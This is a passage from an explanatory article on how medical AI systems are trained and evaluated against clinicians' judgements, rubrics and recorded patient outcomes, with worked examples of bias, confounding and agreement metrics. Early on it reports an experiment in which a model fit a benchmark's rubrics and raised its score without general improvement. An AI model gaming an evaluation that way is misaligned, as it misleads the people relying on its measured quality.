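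The researchers also condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, such as giving calm, ordered next steps when a problem might be serious. GPT-5.1 used these principles to write rubrics for 16,872 more questions, and training on the larger set raised the HealthBench score to 52.9. This method extends the physicians' standards to many more questions with little extra effort, but it would also extend any mistaken beliefs they share.

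An early experiment in the same project shows that a model can fit a benchmark's rubrics closely without learning anything general. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 HealthBench's criteria for 3,000 questions and trained the model to imitate the answers it wrote. The model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on the other 2,000 showed no lasting improvement.

### CLR-voyance: rubrics from the patient's later record

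Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, try to connect rubrics to real patients. They took hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records, and split each one at a random point. The training then works as follows:

1. A language model that can see the whole admission writes a question that a doctor could face at that point, such as whether to change a drug's dose.
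2. It writes a reference answer, which at least one later event in the record must support.
3. It writes a rubric for this patient, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points.
4. The model in training sees only the record up to the split and answers the question. An AI judge scores the answer against the rubric with a weighted sum.

The trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.91% on new admissions, against 77.83% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 75.28% for the original model before training. Most of the gain over the original came from a final step that combined the two models; reinforcement learning alone reached 77.95%. The test used the same kind of rubric and judge as the training, which favours the trained model. Its answers were also nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, which Nagar and colleagues attribute to a reward that favours exhaustive lists of clinical steps. They report that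 a public hospital has used the system to draft notes for more than six months, but the number of notes drafted doesn't show whether patients benefited.

The reward that Nagar and colleagues describe as grounded in outcomes is partly so. A later test result is a fact about the patient that can confirm or rule out a diagnosis. A change of treatment also carries some information about the outcome if the team abandoned a drug because the patient got worse on it. But when the question is which treatment to give, the reference answer is usually what the hospital team did next. The paper's examples are "the actual dose change, the actual transfer event". These are clinical decisions, like the labels that doctors wrote for Watson, except that the patients are real.

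The researchers also used outcomes to select patients, excluding every admission followed by death or readmission within two years so that the model would learn from successful care. This raises the share of effective treatments in the training data, but perhaps not by enough to change which treatment is most common.

The hypothetical group Q from earlier shows why. Of 1,000 such patients, doctors give 800 treatment A, and 400 of them survive. They give the other 200 treatment B, and 130 survive. If a developer keeps only the survivors, 400 of the 530 labels (75%) are A, although B is the better treatment. Comparing the survival rates, 50% for A and 65% for B, would reveal this, but the developer can't calculate them without the records of the patients who died.

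## Does training on recorded outcomes solve the problem?

A developer who keeps every patient's record, including those of patients who died, can use outcomes instead of opinions as labels. Researchers who did this have found mistakes that a model trained on doctors' judgements would have copied. But doctors and hospitals decide who gets treated, who gets tested and what goes into the record, so outcome labels can reflect their choices too.

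### Knee pain that X-ray grades missed

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale. Black and low-income patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade, so some people suspected that the extra pain came from something outside the knee, such as stress.

In 2021 a team that included the Stanford computer scientist Jure Leskovec tested this idea by training a model on knee X-rays labeled with patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes the design. The X-rays came from people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. The model learned to predict each patient's score on a questionnaire about pain in the X-rayed knee, using 25,049 observations of 2,877 people. The team then tested it on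 11,320 observations of 1,295 other people.

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points worse on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same predicted pain. The results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education.

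This suggests that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grades leave out. A model trained to copy the grades would miss that information too, however many radiologists supplied them. The radiologists may have applied the scale correctly, and the scale itself could be the problem. According to Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), it was developed in the 1950s in a population that was not very diverse. Leskovec concluded that "the pain is in the knee", which goes a little too far, since more than half of the racial gap remained unexplained.

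Outcome labels weren't enough on their own. A model trained on them did worse when Black, low-income or less-educated patients were excluded from the training data than when it was trained on equally large but more diverse groups.

A model can also predict an outcome for the wrong reason. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes an experiment on X-rays from the same collection, in which models predicted with surprising accuracy whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models relied on things like differences between clinics and X-ray machines. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that neural networks can also recognise a patient's race from medical scans. A model that did this could predict more pain for Black patients, and seem to explain the racial gap, without finding anything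 wrong in the knee. Neither shortcut would help a model tell which of a patient's knees hurts more, so comparing knees within the same patient is a stronger test.

Developers have since trained more models on patients' own reports of pain and function, according to the review *Machine learning models for clinical and structural knee osteoarthritis prediction*. Other data also show a mismatch between X-ray grades and pain. In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) sorted 20,030 patients of a large American health system into three groups. The typical pain score was 8.1 out of 10 in one group and 4.0 in the group with the worst X-rays, although their average grades were not far apart (2.5 and 2.9). Black patients made up 54% of the first group and 29% of the second.

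### Heart attacks that doctors didn't look for

Outcomes can also expose mistakes in doctors' decisions. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital. When doctors suspect a heart attack, they can order a stress test, which puts the heart under strain, or a catheterisation, which looks for a blocked artery directly. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the visits to predict the results of these tests, then used it to sort the remaining patients by risk.

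For patients who had been tested, the predictions could be compared with the results. An estimated 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained. The average over all tests was $89,714, which would have made testing as a whole look like good value.

Untested patients had no test results, so the researchers looked at what happened to them over the next 30 days. Those with a high predicted risk had serious heart problems at a rate far above the threshold at which existing guidelines call for testing. A third of these events were fatal.

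The doctors might have had good reasons not to test these patients, such as frailty that ruled out treatment. But many of the patients had not even had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and harmless recording of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers also compared patients who arrived during different shifts, because some shifts order more tests than others and patients don't choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were 32% less likely to die in the following year, a difference of 2.5 percentage points. This is much better evidence than the model's predictions alone, because the patients on different shifts were otherwise similar.

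The doctors seemed to oversimplify risk and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. A model trained on their testing decisions would have learned to do the same. The number of undertested patients is less clear. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's estimates range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number tested now, depending on the policy they simulated. Researchers have since planned a randomised trial of an algorithm that guides such testing, according to NBER, an American economics research organisation.

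### When the label is the cost of care

Some labels in medical records don't come from annotators, but they aren't patient outcomes either. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) examined a widely used commercial program that helped health systems find patients who needed extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

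Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose illness is measured in points. Patients with good access to care cost $1,000 a year for each point, and patients with poor access cost $700. If a program offers help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $7,000, patients with good access qualify at 7 points and patients with poor access at 10. Even a model that predicted every patient's cost perfectly would make this mistake, and the usual test, which compares predicted with actual costs, would show no errors.

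Nobody gave an opinion to label these patients, but the bills still reflect thousands of decisions about whom to see, test and treat. They also reflect whether patients could get to a doctor.

Surgery can mislead in the same way if a developer uses it as a sign of need. *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* describes a model that predicts which patients with osteoarthritis will have a knee replaced. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, for example to plan operating theatres. But Alkhatatbeh and colleagues found that the group with severe pain and milder X-rays, in which Black patients were overrepresented, had knee replacements at a lower rate than the group with the worst X-rays. This was so even after they accounted for pain, X-ray grade, age, sex and race. An accurate forecast would give these patients lower scores, and a hospital that read the scores as need would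 keep offering them fewer operations. (The study doesn't show why they had fewer, and some may have had good reasons to avoid surgery.)

### Why a helpful drug can look harmful

Real outcomes cause a different problem when the model has to choose a treatment. The developer wants to know *m*(a, x), the average outcome if all patients like x received treatment a. A model trained on records learns something else:

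o(a, x) = E(outcome | the patient received a, x)

A model trained on recorded outcomes learns the average outcome among the patients whom doctors chose to give treatment *a*. This equals the average outcome if all patients were given *a*, provided that, among patients who look the same in the records, the doctors' choice was unrelated to how well the patients were likely to do. But doctors deliberately give stronger treatments to sicker patients, and the resulting distortion is called *confounding by indication*.

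Suppose a drug reduces deaths by a fifth in both mild and severe disease. Doctors give it to 200 of 1,000 patients with mild disease and 800 of 1,000 with severe disease.

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 16 of 200 (8%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Severe disease | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Everyone | 336 of 1,000 (33.6%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

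If the records show how severe each patient's disease was, a model can compare patients with equally severe disease and learn that the drug helps. If the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and never wrote it down, the model can use only the bottom row. It would then advise against the drug, even though giving it to everyone instead of nobody would cut deaths from 30% to 24%.

The error can also make a treatment look better than it is. In the lung cancer records described earlier, the patients who received radiotherapy lived longer but were also younger. Statistical methods for estimating treatment effects from records can adjust only for recorded differences between patients. They also work only if some patients of each kind received each treatment. If doctors had given the drug to all 1,000 severe patients, the records would contain no comparison for them.

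### Results that exist only for tested patients

Medical tests create a similar gap in the data. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients look identical in the records a model uses, which leave out their ECGs. Doctors see a worrying ECG in 200 of them, test all 200 and find a blocked artery in 100. The other 800 have normal ECGs and receive no further test, although 16 of them have a blockage. A model trained on the test results learns that patients like these have a 50% chance of a blockage, but the true figure for the whole group is 11.6%.

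Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs of this in their own model. Adding ECGs, which they had for some patients, lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of those patients and for every untested patient whom the model had placed in the highest-risk group. The doctors had apparently seen information that the model lacked, so the researchers relied on what later happened to untested patients instead of on predictions.

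Counting every untested patient as healthy causes the opposite error. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, the records will show no heart attacks in that group. Patients whose heart attacks were missed will be labeled healthy, and the model will learn that the whole group is safe.

### How a poor prognosis comes true

After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma and depend on life support. When doctors believe a patient has no chance of waking, most families choose to stop treatment. The patient then dies, which seems to prove the doctors right.

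Suppose 100 patients have the same examination finding, and 20 of them would wake if life support continued. Doctors believe patients with this finding won't recover, so they withdraw life support from 90 of the 100. Two of the other 10 wake. The records show 2 recoveries in 100 patients, so a model trained on them predicts a 2% chance of recovery instead of 20%. If doctors trusted the model and withdrew life support from everyone with the finding, the next set of records would show no recoveries.

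Doctors withdraw care often enough that it can affect recorded outcomes. Among the patients described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, almost all deaths from brain injury came after doctors had withdrawn care. Doctors also limited treatment early in about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients at one American centre. Of these, 1,431 had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest that may have followed limits on treatment. The study asked 38 international experts to estimate these patients' chances of recovery if support had continued, and Shen and colleagues later used those estimates. For 63.8% of the patients who died this way, at least one expert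 put the chance at 1% or more, a level that doctors treat as important in decisions about life support. For 15.9%, all the experts did.

The experts gave most of the patients little chance of recovery. Their median estimate was below 1%, and for 85.8% of patients every expert put the chance below 10%. But the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Some withdrawals may also have come too early. Half of those for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who did recover took more than 91 hours to wake.

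### Ten models with the same score

A developer who wants to predict recovery has to decide how to handle patients whose life support doctors withdrew. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) tried ten ways of doing this, using records of 2,676 patients from a single American centre, including 1,650 whose life support was withdrawn. They use "label indeterminacy" for cases like this, where some labels cannot be known and there is no principled way to choose between the possible substitutes.

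They trained one model for each method and tested it on patients whose outcomes were known. They scored each model by its AUC, which means the same thing as the surgical calculator's c-statistic. They also counted how many withdrawn patients each model gave a 1% or lower chance of recovery, since doctors often use that threshold when deciding whether to continue treatment. The table shows six of the ten methods.

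| What the developer does with withdrawn patients | AUC on known outcomes | Withdrawn patients given 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leaves them out, but gives extra weight to similar patients with known outcomes | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assumes that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copies the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
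| Uses each of three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Uses only the most hopeful expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The AUCs are nearly the same, but the predictions for withdrawn patients are very different. For 323 of these patients (19.6%), at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently. For one patient, the model trained on the most hopeful expert predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model that copied similar patients predicted under 5%. For another patient, the model that copied similar patients predicted the higher chance.

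Every method relies on an assumption that is false or impossible to check. Leaving out patients whose treatment was withdrawn assumes that they resemble the others, but doctors withdrew treatment because these patients looked worse. Giving extra weight to similar patients whose treatment continued works only if such patients exist and the records contain everything that influenced the decision. Using experts' estimates assumes that the experts are right. Schoeffer and colleagues also made the models' predictions more optimistic by using the top of each estimated range, so that "5% to 10%" became 10%.

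A developer who tested these models in the usual way would have no reason to prefer one, and might not notice that the choice mattered. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers also compare models on patients with unknown outcomes, and report how they made the labels and which assumptions are unverified. They also suggest predicting something that can be known, such as how experts judged similar patients in the past.

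### How much weight should the experts get?

Shen and colleagues treat the experts' estimates as probabilities and set their weight with a number, λ. Their model minimises

error on known outcomes + λ × (average squared gap from the experts' estimates)

With λ = 0, the model learns only from patients whose outcomes are known. A larger λ moves its predictions for patients whose outcomes are uncertain closer to the experts' average. A second setting gives extra weight to patients known to have done badly.

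| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, uncertain patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only (λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of experts (λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of experts (λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of recovery and the actual outcome (1 for recovery, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. About 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, and giving each of them a 68% chance would score 0.22. The moderate model did slightly worse than that, and the strong one did much worse because it gave low chances to many people who recovered. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Both the experts' estimates and the weighting contributed to the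 poor scores, as the moderate and strong models gave 8 and 32 times the normal weight to patients with known bad outcomes.

The model trained only on known outcomes learned from a group in which most people recovered, and it gave the uncertain patients much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. The experts' view seems more plausible for many of these patients, who were typically in deeper comas, but no record can confirm this.

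### When a better number doesn't mean a better outcome

When outcomes are slow to appear, developers may use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement meant to stand in for them, such as blood sugar in diabetes. Suppose drug C brings blood sugar to its target in 70% of patients, and 5% have a heart attack. Drug D reaches the target in 50%, and 3% have a heart attack. A model trained on blood sugar would recommend C despite its higher heart attack rate, even though the laboratory results were all correct and unaffected by anyone's opinion.

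Whether a surrogate works can depend on the patient. Randomised trials have shown that a stent, a metal tube that holds an artery open, greatly improves survival when doctors insert it promptly during a heart attack. According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer, stents don't appear to reduce deaths or illness in patients with stable, long-standing artery disease. The artery is open afterwards in both cases, so rewarding a model for open arteries would teach it something useful about emergency patients but mislead it about stable ones.

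More accurate diagnosis and closer adherence to guidelines are also only steps towards better outcomes. UC Davis Health's *New study finds AI model improves heart attack detection* (2025) reports that an AI system for reading ECGs identified severe heart attacks more accurately than standard triage, with far fewer false alarms. That should help, because fast treatment saves lives, but detection accuracy doesn't measure survival. Medical Xpress' *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (2024) reports that doctors with AI support for treating suspected heart attacks used more evidence-based care, but their patients' cardiovascular outcomes didn't improve.

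### Which outcome should count?

Even with complete and accurate records, a developer has to choose which outcome to train the model on. Suppose 80% of patients survive on treatment E, and 56% survive and can live independently. On treatment F, those figures are 70% and 63%. A model trained on survival would recommend E, while a model trained on independent survival would recommend F. The better choice depends on what each patient values, so more data wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

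The cardiac arrest studies had to choose what counts as a good outcome. Elmer and colleagues included patients who left hospital conscious but dependent on others, because most of them improve over the following months. Many other studies count the same condition as a poor outcome, although they usually assess it three or six months after the arrest. Shen and colleagues used Elmer and colleagues' definition, so their model's "favourable recovery" includes people who need help with daily life, though a family reading the prediction may understand the term differently.

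Cut-offs involve similar judgements. In one of the knee models in the 2025 review, pain counts as getting worse if it rises by at least 9 points on a questionnaire over four years, so a patient whose pain rises by 8 points counts as stable. The estimate that 62% of heart tests were poor value depends on the researchers' limit of $150,000 per year of life. Experts and patients should help make these decisions, and the developer should state them openly, because an outcome label looks like a plain fact and can hide them.

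### Matching labels to questions

The best label depends on what the developer wants the model to answer.

| Question | Suitable labels | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What will probably happen to this patient under usual care? | Outcomes, if hospitals record them for nearly everyone | Usual care may change or differ elsewhere |
| Is there a damaged blood vessel in this photograph? | Expert grades | Experts may miss the same subtle signs |
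| Is this letter clear and kind? | Judgements by patients and clinicians | Readers may prefer a pleasant letter to an accurate one |
| How severe is this patient's disease? | Expert grades and the patient's symptoms | The model may use shortcuts such as the type of scanner |
| Would this patient have recovered with more treatment? | Known outcomes and expert estimates, reported separately | Nobody can check the estimates |
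| Which treatment would help this patient most? | Outcomes under each treatment, with clinicians' knowledge of why doctors chose it | Unrecorded differences between patients |

An accurate forecast can still be a dangerous guide to treatment. If intensive treatment keeps deaths rare among patients with a certain condition, a model will correctly predict that they are at low risk. If a hospital then treated them less intensively, more of them would die than the model predicted.

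Expert labels are also better when waiting for outcomes would be reckless, as with bevacizumab for a patient who is bleeding severely.

Combining labels works best when each kind supplies something the other lacks. The knee model learned to predict both patients' pain and 19 visible features of the joint that radiologists had graded. Clinicians can similarly point out what they look at before choosing a drug, so that hospitals start recording it. Their opinion of which drug works better should carry less weight if the records, or preferably a randomised trial, can show which does.

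## What does agreement with clinicians prove?

Developers who have no outcome data usually test a medical AI system by comparing its answers with clinicians' answers. A high score means the system answers much as those clinicians do. How often it is right depends on how often the clinicians are right, which the comparison can't measure.

### Concordance and kappa

Concordance is the share of cases in which a system's recommendation matches that of clinicians. Suppose every case is a yes-or-no question, the clinicians are right 90% of the time, and the system agrees with them 90% of the time. If every disagreement falls on a case that the clinicians got wrong, the system is always right. If every disagreement falls on a case that they got right, the system is right only 80% of the time. In general, if clinicians are right with frequency e and the system agrees with them with frequency a, its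 accuracy lies between

e + a − 1 and 1 − |e − a|

If clinicians are right 75% of the time and a model agrees with them 90% of the time, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 85%. A developer therefore needs another source of information about the clinicians' accuracy. A system that is better than its clinicians also has to disagree with them sometimes. In the P and Q example, the rule that saved the most patients agreed with the clinicians much less often than the imitating model did.

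Agreement can also be high by chance. If doctors recommend chemotherapy for 90% of patients, and a program recommends it for a randomly chosen 90%, they will agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of patients. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With an observed agreement of 90%, kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is a better guide than concordance to whether the program has learned anything about the doctors' choices. But it doesn't compare the ratings with the correct answers, so two raters who make all the same mistakes have a kappa of 1.

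Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose an AI judge fails 90% of the answers that clinicians call unsafe and passes 90% of those they call safe. Its kappa is 0.80 if half of the answers are unsafe and 0.43 if 5% are, although its error rates are the same in both cases.

### What counted as a match for Watson

Researchers tested Watson for Oncology by comparing its advice with the treatments chosen by hospitals' multidisciplinary teams of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists.

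Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies of agreement between Watson and clinicians. Concordance was 81.5% (eight studies, 1,807 patients) when both "recommended" and "for consideration" treatments, Watson's top and middle groups, counted as a match, and 52.7% (nine studies, 2,463 patients) when only "recommended" ones did. In the seven studies that reported every category (1,738 patients), the figures were 84.1% and 55.2%, so the definition of a match changed the result by about 29 percentage points. A program that listed every treatment as "for consideration" would reach 100% on the looser definition without giving any useful advice.

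Agreement also depends on which treatments the system can recommend. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied 235 patients with stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China. Concordance was 54.5% on the looser definition. Of the 107 patients whose treatment didn't match Watson's recommendations, 55 had received SOX, a chemotherapy combination common in China that Watson didn't offer. Adding SOX to Watson's options would have raised concordance to 77.9% without changing any patient's treatment or survival.

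Tian and colleagues had also excluded 63 patients whose cases Watson couldn't handle. Counting them as mismatches would lower concordance to 43%.

### Did patients live longer when Watson agreed?

Tian and colleagues followed the patients until January 2019, by which time 70 had died. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. Tian and colleagues took this as evidence that using AI is safe and effective.

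After adjustment for cancer stage, how abnormal the cancer cells looked, and HER2 status (whether the tumour has a protein that some drugs target), patients with matching treatment died at about 37% of the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.374). The study's abstract gives 0.312 as the adjusted hazard ratio, but according to the results table, this is the unadjusted figure.

Two senior doctors entered these patients' details into Watson after the patients had been treated, so the program had no effect on their care. The study compares patients whose doctors chose a treatment that Watson accepted with patients whose doctors chose something else, and the doctors didn't choose at random.

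Patients whose treatment matched the program's recommendation could survive more often than the others even if all the treatments worked equally well. Suppose there are 100 patients with early cancer, 80% of whom survive whatever the treatment, and 100 with late cancer, 20% of whom do. If the program agrees with the doctors on 80 of the early cases and 40 of the late ones, 60% of the patients with matching treatment survive (72 of 120), compared with 35% of the others (28 of 80).

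The two groups in Qingdao differed in a similar way. Stage I or II cancers made up 21% of the matching group and 8% of the other. The most extensive lymph node spread occurred in 38% of the matching group and 52% of the other. Tian and colleagues report no statistically significant differences, but in a study of this size, a difference that doesn't reach significance can still affect survival.

Stage doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, since adjusting for it and the two other factors changed the hazard ratio only from 0.312 to 0.374. The patients whose treatment didn't match were also slightly younger and fitter. But the analysis didn't adjust separately for lymph nodes or for what patients could afford, which Tian and colleagues say limited the use of some drugs. Six patients in the mismatched group took apatinib, which doctors use for advanced stomach cancer after other drugs have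 failed.

The SOX patients are another reason to doubt that following Watson's advice caused the longer survival. They made up just over half of the mismatched group, and Tian and colleagues cite evidence that SOX is about as effective as the alternatives. If so, following Watson's advice would have helped these patients little. Either the other 52 patients did very badly, or something besides the choice of treatment explains much of the 13.6-month gap. The study doesn't report survival separately for the SOX patients, which would help to settle this.

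Among the 77 patients with stage IV cancer, survival didn't differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.25). This is only weak evidence against a general benefit from Watson's choices, because the sample was small and included 11 patients who had surgery that Watson hadn't recommended. The hospital reserved such surgery for patients who had already responded well to drugs. The study is inconsistent about stage II, reporting a significant difference in the results section but no significant difference in the discussion.

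Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, found a similar pattern in 175 patients at a hospital in Wenzhou, China. Concordance was 66.9%, and patients whose treatment didn't match Watson's recommendations died at 2.8 times the rate of the others. The equivalent hazard ratio for patients whose treatment did match is 0.36, very close to the one from Qingdao.

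Two similar results are less likely to be due to chance, but the same kind of confounding could have produced both. In Wenzhou, concordance fell from 87.5% in stage I to 47.1% in stage IV, so a mismatch was partly a sign of advanced cancer. Mao and colleagues suggest that some patients with late-stage disease gave up treatment or chose a cheaper one because they couldn't afford chemotherapy after surgery.

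Thirteen other patients received more treatment than Watson advised, and Mao and colleagues say these patients did better. If the extra treatment helped them, Watson's advice wasn't the best available. If they did better because they were richer or healthier, the same differences could also explain why patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived longer. The time patients lived without the cancer returning didn't differ significantly (P = 0.059), and follow-up lasted three years at most.

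### How accurate is HealthBench's grader?

OpenAI compared grades from GPT-4.1, HealthBench's AI judge, with physicians' grades and reported "clinician-level agreement". Kaul and Khurshid examined what this meant in 5,105 cases where GPT-4.1 and two clinicians had each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors.

| Clinicians' judgements | GPT-4.1: no errors | GPT-4.1: has errors |
|---|---|---|
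| Both: no errors | 3,175 | 221 |
| Split | 1,050 | 208 |
| Both: has errors | 246 | 205 |

Measured by agreement with clinicians, GPT-4.1 does as well as a clinician. It matched a clinician's judgement 78.5% of the time, while the two clinicians matched each other 75.4% of the time.

Kaul and Khurshid then asked how accurate GPT-4.1 could be, given these counts. Suppose the three graders were right in the 3,380 cases (3,175 + 205) where they all agreed. In the other 1,725 cases, at least one clinician disagreed with GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 was wrong in all 1,725, its accuracy is 3,380 / 5,105 = 66.2%, and the clinicians' is about 88%. If it was right in all of them, its accuracy is 100% and the clinicians' is 78.5%. The counts are the same either way, so they can't show which is closer to the truth.

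Both extremes are unlikely, since the lower one, 66.2%, requires GPT-4.1 to be wrong whenever a clinician disagreed with it. But the true figure could be even lower, because all three graders could have made the same mistake in some of the 3,380 cases.

Clinicians said "no errors" in 78.8% of their judgements, so a grader that always said "no errors" would have agreed with them slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did. Kappa is only 0.24 between GPT-4.1 and a clinician, and 0.26 between the two clinicians. When one clinician found an error, the other also found one 42% of the time, but GPT-4.1 did so only 29% of the time. GPT-4.1 found no errors in 246 of the 451 answers in which both clinicians found one. It offset this lower agreement on errors by agreeing more often that answers were correct.

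Clinicians disagree about other HealthBench criteria too. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, compared with 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty.

### Rare errors

High agreement with clinicians is easiest to reach when nearly all answers are acceptable, but that is also when it is least useful for assessing how a judge handles the dangerous ones. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an invented example of 100 AI-written notes, five of which clinicians consider unsafe because they omit an instruction to seek emergency care. Judge A passes every note, while Judge B fails all five unsafe notes and five safe ones. The table adds a third judge, C, which checks a different set of 100 notes.

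| Judge | Unsafe notes | Caught | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95% | 0.64 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 0.64 |

Agreement is the same for all three judges. Kappa shows the problem with judge A, but it doesn't distinguish B from C because it counts a missed danger and a false alarm equally. A hospital would probably prefer B, which wastes some clinicians' time, to C, which misses half of the unsafe notes. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the full counts and the judge's sensitivity, the share of unsafe notes it catches.

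In an evaluation of a decision-support system for children's care, AI judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a scale. But when the researchers asked for a simple pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, when AI judges and clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they rarely named the same omission.

A judge's results can also change with its instructions. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (2026) warns that agreement with experts may vary with the task, model, prompt and criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

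Small tests are likely to miss rare errors. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (2026) compared answers about hip replacement with a German guideline and found no major errors in the 26 answers from each ChatGPT model. A model that made major errors in 11% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of giving 26 answers without one. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence would take about 300 answers without a major error. According to the study, its results don't show that any of the systems is safe.

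### When experts disagree about the right answer

The measured benefit of AI help can disappear when the reference standard changes. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with help from an AI model. The X-rays came from a public collection, and the model was trained on that collection's labels. Scored against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI's help.

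A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays without seeing the original labels. They considered 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant in the main analysis.

Most of the original gain came from the AI moving students towards the public labels on the 23 images that the new panel couldn't decide on. Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' score against those labels by 7.7 percentage points on these images and by 2.5 points on the others. Counting all 23 images as healthy, or all as diseased, also left no significant gain.

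The new panel wasn't clearly more reliable than the old labels. Before discussion, agreement among its members was low (kappa 0.18 on the five-grade scale), and their grades were higher on average than those in the collection. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude only that the result depends on which experts supply the answers. Neither the panel's grades nor the old labels measure patients' knee pain.

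Experts can disagree about treatment decisions in the same way. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 synthetic lung cancer cases, each with a proposed drug. The task is to judge whether the case supports the drug, partially supports it, doesn't support it, or lacks the information needed to tell. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases. The first matched the reference label in all 50 and the second in 34, so they agreed with each other on 34 (kappa 0.55). A system that copied the first oncologist perfectly would score 100% against the first oncologist's labels and 68% against the second's.

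The second oncologist matched 19 of the 20 reference labels for clearly unsupported drugs. Disagreement was greatest when information was missing. The reference label was "insufficient information" in ten cases, but the second oncologist chose it in only one. In the other nine, the genetic evidence often seemed enough to the oncologist without details of the patient's fitness or earlier treatment. Three other disagreements were about whether an approved drug counts as fully supported if it may not be the best one.

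Ashrafi and colleagues deliberately included 30 cases on which AI systems disagreed, so oncologists would probably agree more often on ordinary cases. The patients were invented, so there are no outcomes to show which oncologist was right.

### How common these tests are

*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025 that evaluated language models in medicine. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and the rest used simulated situations or exam-style tasks. Of the 1,048, 19 were prospective randomised trials.

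Kaul and Khurshid looked more closely at the 789 studies in this collection that were at least nominally about treatment, and sorted them by what each one used as the correct answer.

| Source of the correct answer | Studies |
|---|---|
| Opinions of clinicians or other experts | 399 |
| Guidelines | 303 |
| Patient outcomes in medical records or registries | 47 |
| Patient outcomes in randomised trials | 4 |
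| Official drug leaflets | 4 |
| Other or unclear | 32 |

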